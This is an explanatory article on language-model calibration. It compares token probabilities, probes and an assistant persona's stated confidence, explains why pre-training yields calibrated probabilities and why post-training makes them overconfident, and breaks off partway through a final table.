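# The gap between what a language model's probabilities contain and what its persona says

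## The predictor, the character it plays, and three ways to read what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Users of ChatGPT or Claude rarely see those probabilities. They talk to an assistant, which answers in sentences and says how sure it is when asked. Researchers can examine both, and they have often found that the probabilities, or the network's internal activity, can track the truth better than the assistant's words do. Some people infer that a more capable predictor lies behind the assistant character. Whether they are right depends on details that are easy to confuse, starting with what the network computes.

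### What a base model computes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 50,257 probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows a few entries from one such list. The input named the capitals of the United States, India and the United Kingdom, and ended with "The capital of Ghana is".

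| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Acc | 0.99 |
| Ab | 0.0068 |
| Kum | 0.00067 |
| Con | 0.00026 |
| Ghana | 0.00023 |
| Abu | 0.00014 |
| Tem (23rd in rank) | 0.000012 |

"Acc" begins Accra, the right answer. "Kum" presumably begins Kumasi, Ghana's second city, so even the small probabilities carry some geography.

Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is a product, in which each factor takes the earlier tokens as given:

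p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. It can pick the token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding).

The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers feed the network a vast body of text and adjust its parameters to lower its loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The value of −log p is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A network with only this training is called a base model. The loss doesn't measure truth, so where people commonly write something false, the network lowers its loss by predicting the falsehood. Predicting well still requires a great deal of knowledge, because plenty of text is correct.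 For example, the worked solution that follows "What is 347 × 28?" is hard to predict without some grasp of multiplication.

### From base model to assistant

That last example comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which also explains how a text predictor becomes something people can talk to. A base model will already play an assistant, crudely, if its input looks like a conversation. The developer formats the input as a transcript with labelled turns for a human and an assistant, puts the user's question in the human's turn, and has the model continue from the start of the assistant's turn. The chat window shows only the continuation. One prompt from 2021 opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

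Developers then turn the network into a chat model by training it further, in a phase called post-training. This phase includes training by example, in which the network learns to predict good responses to instructions, with the same loss as before. It also includes training by reward. The network produces responses, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable.

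*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that predictive training and reward training pull probabilities in different directions. Predictive training has its lowest loss when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reward training scores single outputs, and a network gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the evidence only narrowly favours it. In practice, developers limit this tendency by penalising the network for moving far from its pre-trained distribution.

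Post-training leaves much of the text predictor in place. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's chat models, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no turn labels around them. The model continued the text as though it were part of a data file, rather than writing a poem. It closed the quotation mark and added the brackets and Python version number of a programmer's notebook.

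### Predictor and persona

"The model" can therefore mean either the predictor or the persona. The predictor is the trained network, which assigns probabilities to the next token whatever character is speaking. The persona, or character, is the speaker whose words the predictor is producing. In a chat, this is usually the assistant.

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared the predictor to the laws of physics and its characters to the things that move under those laws. One student failing an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out passing, since another student under the same laws may pass. Similarly, a wrong answer from one prompted character is poor evidence of what a different prompt would bring out. On this account, pre-training makes a network realistic rather than correct, and the predictor's power limits how able its characters can be but doesn't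 guarantee any minimum ability. As janus concedes, the analogy is loose in one important way. Knowledge in a language model cannot belong to the characters alone, because the network stores a vast amount of it.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the assistant as a part that the network improvises. Suppose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked who holds the title, the assistant will name France, the 2018 winners, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have done so. The predictor and the character are both wrong in this case. In a game of twenty questions, by contrast, the assistant claims to have an object in mind, but regenerating its final reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits all the earlier answers, so the character has reported a choice that the network never made. Shanahan and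 colleagues limit their analysis to base models and warn that reinforcement learning may erode the distinction between predictor and character.

Marks and colleagues extend the picture to chat models. They hold that post-training mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, out of the many that the network learned to simulate in pre-training. They also offer a good analogy for the Assistant's errors. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may believe it too, in which case there is no gap to find. (They add a third possibility, that the line serves some purpose of the author's own, which belongs to the separate dispute over whether the predictor has aims.) A transcript alone can't show which case applies, so researchers look for other ways to read what the model knows.

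### Three readings of one question

Token probabilities come from the model's output layer. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For a free answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the sequence, and often takes a per-token average because every extra token shrinks the product. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. The probability of answering Paris is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every string that means it. Nobody can list all those strings, so researchers sample many answers, group them by meaning and count the answers in each group.

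Wagner and Abend raise a deeper objection to reading token probabilities as beliefs about the world. They imagine a coin biased towards heads, say one that lands heads 60% of the time. A network that imitates text will give "heads" a probability that matches how often the word appears in people's writing about coins. A network trained to give the best single answer should put all its probability on "heads", since that guess is right most often. Neither is trained to output 60%, so Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it. The objection is weaker for multiple-choice questions put to a base model. A single token then gives the whole answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that the probabilities often match the model's accuracy.

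Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, between input and output. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" from those numbers.

The third reading is the answer the character gives and, if someone asks, how confident it says it is, in words ("fairly confident") or as a percentage. An ordinary user sees only this reading.

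*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on which these give different results: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers scored six candidate answers with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They used the probability of generating each answer and a score called P(True). To get P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and read the probability of the token "True". This is also a token probability, but it is the probability that the model judges the answer correct, not the probability that it generates the answer.

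| Candidate answer | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Right–wrong pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

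The character's stated answer follows from the generation column. Because "BMW" has a probability of 0.761, greedy decoding must produce it, and random sampling will do so about three times in four. In 1,000 samples the model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it did produce "Volvo". There is no figure for stated confidence on this question. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking the model to rate its confidence on several numerical scales, found that this worked poorly on their questions, and used P(True) instead.

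It is tempting to read the table as a character that is ignorant and a network that knows. The probe does put both right answers above all four wrong ones. But its highest score is 0.465, which, taken as a probability, means that "Volvo Buses" is more likely wrong than right, and it gives the equally acceptable "Volvo" only 8%. P(True) has the opposite fault, with scores above 0.92 for four answers of which two are wrong. A reading can order answers well and still attach poor numbers to them. (This is also a single question, picked to illustrate the effect.)

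### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It ignores confidence altogether.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A reading is calibrated if, for every level p,

P(right | confidence = p) = p

so that of all the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The property belongs to a set of questions, and a model may have it on trivia and lack it on mathematics.

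The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin is off by 0.20 and the second by nothing, and each holds half the answers:

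ECE = ½ × |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

Discrimination is how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. It is measured by the AUC (area under the curve, which many papers write AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which make 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and the two tie in 4,500, so the AUC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or 0.55. The pair count in the Volvo table applies the same idea within one question.

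A further measure, the Brier score, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The model in the example scores 0.245. By comparison, a forecaster who looks up the overall success rate, 65%, and states it for every answer is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 65% of those answers are right. But this forecaster cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

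| Confidence stated for the two groups of answers | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for everything | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The constant forecaster beats the original model on ECE and even on the Brier score. In the last row, someone with an answer key has relabelled every "90%" as "70%". This removes the calibration error but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. An outsider can therefore repair bad calibration after the fact. Bad discrimination is more serious, because relabelling can't add information that the scores lack. A chat model with badly calibrated probabilities may have lost none of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

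Real models can come close to the constant forecaster. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models, with at most 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, a probe, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. The models were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence had the best ECE, at 0.037, against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement. The order reversed by Brier score, with agreement at 0.147, the probe at 0.152 and stated confidence at 0.171. A forecaster who said 28% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average. After calibration, it never rose above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, and it separated right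 from wrong answers about half as well as agreement did.

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, a weakness that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses. The figures above use fifteen bins. With ten bins and the same answers, the ECE of the probe in Ghosh and colleagues' study drops from 0.050 to 0.034, almost the same as stated confidence at 0.033. Published comparisons disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. The claim that a model's probabilities "know more" than its persona therefore means little without a stated measure.

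### When the readings disagree

The readings should disagree somewhat, because each discards some information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence with a confidence computed from token probabilities. Linear probes on the hidden states just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence and up to 58% in token-based confidence, and the information they captured about one was largely separate from what they captured about the other. The paper treats both measures as lossy readouts of a richer internal representation. Yet the same hidden states were slightly worse than token-based confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 against 0.62.

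The six rows of numbers for the Volvo question fit at least three explanations. The network may represent the right maker but fail to use that information in its output. It may be predicting, reasonably well, the kind of speaker who hears "B58" and thinks of the engine. Or the probe may favour "Volvo Buses" for a simpler reason, such as the word "Volvo" in the question, in which case the score is weak evidence of what the network represents. Only the first explanation comes close to describing a predictor that knows something its character does not. The open question is what a disagreement between token probabilities, hidden states and stated answers shows about the predictor.

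## Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

When a base model's probabilities match frequencies, the match is a by-product of the loss, −log p, not something developers train for. A question with only two possible answers is enough to show why.

### The loss for two possible answers

Suppose the same question appears many times in the training text, followed by "yes" 70% of the time and by "no" the other 30%. If the network gives "yes" the probability q, its average loss on these passages is

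L(q) = −0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of L is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where L is lowest. For any other frequency and any number of answers, the loss is also lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has the same top answer as one that gives it 0.70, but its average loss is more than twice as high because its loss on each "no" is 4.6.

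Real networks don't reach this minimum on every question, and many questions never occur twice. But calibration requires much less. Suppose a network gives its top answer a probability of 70% on thousands of different yes-or-no questions, but the text matches that answer only 60% of the time. The average loss is 0.696. Lowering each 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, without the network learning anything about any particular question.

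*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this: a predictor is well calibrated if no simple function applied to its outputs would noticeably lower its loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers memorised small training sets, so a low training loss didn't imply a low loss on new images, and some were severely overconfident. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

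### Multiple-choice questions and P(True)

When the answer is a single letter, calibrated token probabilities are also calibrated answer probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first large studies to test this, using Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt gave a question, lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters. The largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

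The result depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples didn't fix this. To be calibrated on the ordinary format, a model only has to compare a few concrete options, which is easier than judging whether each one is correct.

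For that harder judgement, Kadavath and colleagues used P(True), the score from the Volvo example, with "True" and "False" as lettered options. On answers taken from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. On the model's own answers, with no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, but the ranking of right answers above wrong ones improved much less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

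A model's own answers are harder for it to judge because any wrong answer it samples is already fairly plausible according to its own probabilities. Consistent with this, models of every size could more easily judge answers written by smaller models. Still, the answers with P(True) above 50% were right substantially more often than the model's answers in general, so P(True) contains information that a single sampled answer lacks.

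### From tokens to meanings

Open-ended questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can be read, so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers and grouped them by meaning. They put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers from the model's unmodified distribution. For mathematics, a program usually extracted the final result. For other questions, a second language model shortened each answer and judged which answers meant the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is counted as correct if that group matches the reference answer. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

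This method needs only generated text, so researchers can use it on commercial models that don't expose their probabilities. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) applies it to five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the largest group and measuring its share in the same samples biases the share slightly upwards, so one variant in the paper chooses the group using 25 samples and measures its share in the other 25.

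Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about easy adjustments to explain why calibration should appear at the level of a whole answer's meaning, even though nothing in next-token training refers to that meaning. Suppose a model's leading answer has a 70% share on a set of questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses that answer by 9/14, then rescaling so that the total is one again, lowers the answer's share to 60%. It also lowers the average loss by 0.023, the same reduction as with the yes-or-no questions. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers if and only if no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. The proof works for any rule that sorts answers into groups, whether or not the groups correspond to meanings.

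They then assume that pre-training has already found every such adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. They have no proof of this, though earlier work proved a similar but weaker claim. The assumption is modest because it doesn't require the network to be close to the best possible predictor.

What makes an adjustment easy to learn? The network has to carry it out one token at a time. To make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it must change the probability of the very first token, which might be "It's" or "The" and could equally begin an answer about Rome. The correct change is

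new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [1 + (k − 1) × g]

where k is the factor for the leading group (0.64 above) and g is the probability that an answer starting this way will end up in that group. A token that always leads to "Paris" gets the full factor, and a token that never does gets a factor of one. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a network with access to g needs only a small extra circuit to make the correction. That a small circuit exists doesn't prove that training will find it, so their conclusion is a conjecture: a base model will be calibrated on meanings if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed.

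This mechanism requires information about the model's eventual answer to be easy to extract before the model starts writing. The answer does not need to be correct, and the model does not need to be able to describe its confidence in words. To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, to directly output the answers that a model would eventually give to school mathematics problems. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of answer. When the adapter imitated the model's answers badly, the model also tended to be badly calibrated. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it is a correlation across fifteen cases on one dataset.

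Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model to predict, before answering, the probability that its answer would be right. On unseen trivia questions, the predictions had an AUC of 0.864. Without further training, they also did well on arithmetic (0.928), but much worse on school mathematics problems (0.624) and a story-completion test (0.606). So a network can learn to predict its own success from the question, but this ability transfers unevenly to other kinds of questions.

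### How well calibrated base models are

Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly every base model they tested was well calibrated when it answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (school-level math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4-era models).

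The table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed form of ECE. Zero means perfect calibration.

| Base model | Short answer | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

The last column looks like bad news for reasoning, but the base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always correct, yet it often had only a weak lead over the others. If it has 60% of the samples and is right nearly every time, the calibration error is large and the answer is excellent. The failure fits the proposed mechanism, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts. The mathematics itself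 isn't the obstacle, since the same models are calibrated on the same problems when they answer at once. (The theory explains why calibration can fail here. It doesn't explain why the error should be towards underconfidence.)

Model size made no clear difference to the calibration of short and full-sentence answers. This differs from the 2022 finding that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options, but the two studies measured different things, and the conjecture about meanings has no explicit role for size. The conjecture also covers only the leading answer, so a model could have the right confidence in that answer and still divide the remaining probability badly among the alternatives. Nor does the conjecture imply that models trained by reward will be calibrated, and many of the remaining evaluations tested such models.

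Calibration on short answers doesn't carry over to long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a base model's loss on human text with its entropy, which is the average of −log p on text that the model generates itself. In a calibrated model the two are equal. When models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens, the entropy of the generated text kept rising, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. A network is trained to continue text that people wrote, but during generation it continues its own text, where one odd token can disrupt everything after it.

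Larger models barely reduced this error for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues estimate that it shrinks roughly as size to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even at an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

### Probable text and true text

So far "right" has meant agreement with a reference answer, but the loss measures agreement with text. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of miscalibration. Miscalibration is probabilistic when a model's samples don't match a specified distribution, and semantic when its confidence doesn't reflect correctness. Pre-training directly trains a model to match human text, which makes its confidence reflect correctness only to the extent that people write what is true.

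Suppose that 80% of the passages that ask what happens if you crack your knuckles go on to say that you get arthritis, which is false. The network's loss is lowest when it assigns that answer a probability of 80%. On a test made up entirely of such questions, it would be 80% confident and always wrong, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.80. No adjustment that reduced this error would also reduce the loss on the training text.

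Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test of this kind, *TruthfulQA*, with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, myth or conspiracy theory. They call false answers that are likely given the training text "imitative falsehoods". The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. "Truthful" included evasions such as "No comment". Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% for the person.

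Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that mirrors reflect light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers had discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have produced this trend, but another family of models that played no part in the selection showed it too. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. Together, these results are good evidence that the models were reproducing common errors and not just failing because of odd phrasing.

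It is less clear whether GPT-3 contained the right answers. Different prompts changed how often it was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. The gain in truthfulness therefore came largely from answers that avoided the question, which is little evidence that the model contained better ones.

The format of the question made more difference. Lin and colleagues also ran a version in which they computed the probability of each true and false reference answer separately, without showing the model the list. No model did significantly better than chance. Kadavath and colleagues later put TruthfulQA to their own models with the options visible and lettered. The largest was well calibrated, and accuracy no longer fell with size. One plausible reason is that lettered options resemble an exam, and the letter that follows an exam question is usually the correct one. The predictor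 would then be matching the text in both cases, but the text of an exam is more reliable. (The models were different too, and the options themselves may have helped. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.)

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest as a way to rank models. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often had the highest scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a chat model, so its score doesn't show that next-token prediction alone now favours the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception to their results, since its correct answers don't follow the distribution of the training text.

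### Why a calibrated model still writes falsehoods

A model trained on error-free text would still give wrong answers. If it is perfectly calibrated and gives each of its answers a probability of 70%, three in ten will be wrong. The error rate can be much higher for facts missing from the training text, such as a particular person's birthday, where the model can do no better than spread its probability over the year. Giving each of 365 dates an equal probability correctly represents the model's uncertainty, but a program that samples from this distribution will print a specific date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

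*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model makes false statements about arbitrary facts, which it can't work out from other facts. The bound should be close to the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample have appeared only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for those unseen items.

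Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. For s = 20% and N = 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

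The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often real text and the model's own text fall among the strings to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of those strings up or down. If δ isn't zero, a small rescaling lowers the loss, so pre-training should leave δ small. (This is calibration at a single threshold, a weaker property than a low ECE.)

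The bound still allows a language model that makes no errors. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to all others makes none, but it is a very poor model of human text and its δ is large. A base model says "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in similar text, and that rate may differ from how often the model lacks the answer.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each reply stated the date without any sign of doubt, and only comparing them reveals that the model was guessing. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so the comparison doesn't reveal the correct date.

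## How post-training changes the calibration of token probabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. The report plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions, before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007, which is close to perfect, to 0.074.

Those figures look smaller than most later ones partly because OpenAI pooled the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is wrong 20% of the time. Its ECE is 0.20 if only the chosen answers count, but 0.10 if every option counts, because three-quarters of the pooled probabilities are for options the model rejected, usually correctly. The report also compared only two versions of one model, so it couldn't separate the effect of the training from that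 of the chat format. Researchers needed open models to do that.

### Six open models on the same questions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU in three setups and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D in each. In the first, the base model received the question, the options and the word "Answer:" as plain text. In the second, the chat model received the same plain text. In the third, the question was in the user's turn of a chat, and the chat model continued from "Answer:" in the assistant's turn.

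| Model | ECE, base model | ECE, chat model on plain text | ECE, chat model in chat format | Accuracy, first and last form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
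| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% → 72.9% |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. The training itself adds 0.131 to the average expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format adds another 0.027. So removing the chat format's turn labels does not restore good calibration.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. A model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma's error rate in the chat format is 0.419 and its ECE is 0.421, so it must have been almost certain of nearly everything, including the two answers in five that were wrong. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their measures as covering all four options. But Gemma's Brier score of 0.416 is higher than any four-option average could be at that accuracy, so the figures appear to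 describe the chosen answers only.)

Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies the paper reports are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions. If so, Qwen3 30B's gain in accuracy amounts to five questions, and the accuracy gains for individual models are unreliable. All six models lost calibration, and for most of them this loss was much larger than the gain in accuracy.

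Post-training also worsened the calibration of P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed each of a question's four options in turn. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.027 to 0.113 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.021 to 0.655 for Gemma 3 4B. Since only one option in four is right, a model that gave every option a P(True) of 1 would have an ECE of 0.75, and the Gemma chat model came close to doing that.

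### Training by example and training by preference

If calibration comes from the pre-training loss, then post-training on examples should leave it roughly intact, because that stage keeps the same loss. The theory doesn't predict what training by reward or preference will do to calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version that other developers had trained by example, and a version that those developers had then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled full-sentence answers and grouped them by meaning, as in their tests of base models. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the model trained only by example were better calibrated.

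This result comes from a single family of models, and other evidence complicates it. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. Every post-training method it examined worsened calibration on trivia questions. The paper also cites earlier work that found overconfidence after both training by example and training on human feedback.

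Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agreed in meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in one answer. Training by example teaches a model a uniform style, which makes its phrasing more predictable. This could raise the average token probability without changing how the model divides its answers between "Paris" and "Rome". The theory also covers only models whose loss on new text is as low as easy adjustments can make it, and training repeatedly on a small set of examples may not produce such a model. It seems safest to say that training by example can preserve calibration and that training by preference usually doesn't.

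Post-training does not always make models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chat models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, as the base models were, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

### Why reward makes probabilities more extreme

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and on questions like it the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. A base model with the lowest possible log loss on correct answers gives them 60% and 40%. Now replace the loss with a reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

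0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This increases with q up to q = 1, so the best policy is to give the first answer every time. Pure reward maximisation therefore turns a 60/40 split into 100/0.

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is a strength β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The training then maximises

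0.4 + 0.2q − β × [q log(q / 0.6) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.4)]

Setting the slope to zero gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.2 / β

With β = 0.1, the odds on the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11 to 1. The probabilities become 92% and 8%. For any number of answers, the solution is

new p(answer) ∝ base p(answer) × exp(reward / β)

DPO has the same target distribution but doesn't use a separate reward model. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, because the result depends on the size of the penalty relative to the rewards. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum.

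Predictive training would undo this kind of rescaling, because moving the predicted probabilities from 60/40 to 92/8 raises the average log loss from 0.67 to 1.05. Reward training doesn't penalize that increase, so it would not necessarily undo the rescaling.

If the base model is calibrated and has two candidate answers, the answer with base probability p earns an average reward of p and the other earns 1 − p. The new probability q therefore satisfies

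log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β

| Base model's probability | After reward training, β = 1 | After reward training, β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, then log-odds divided by 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
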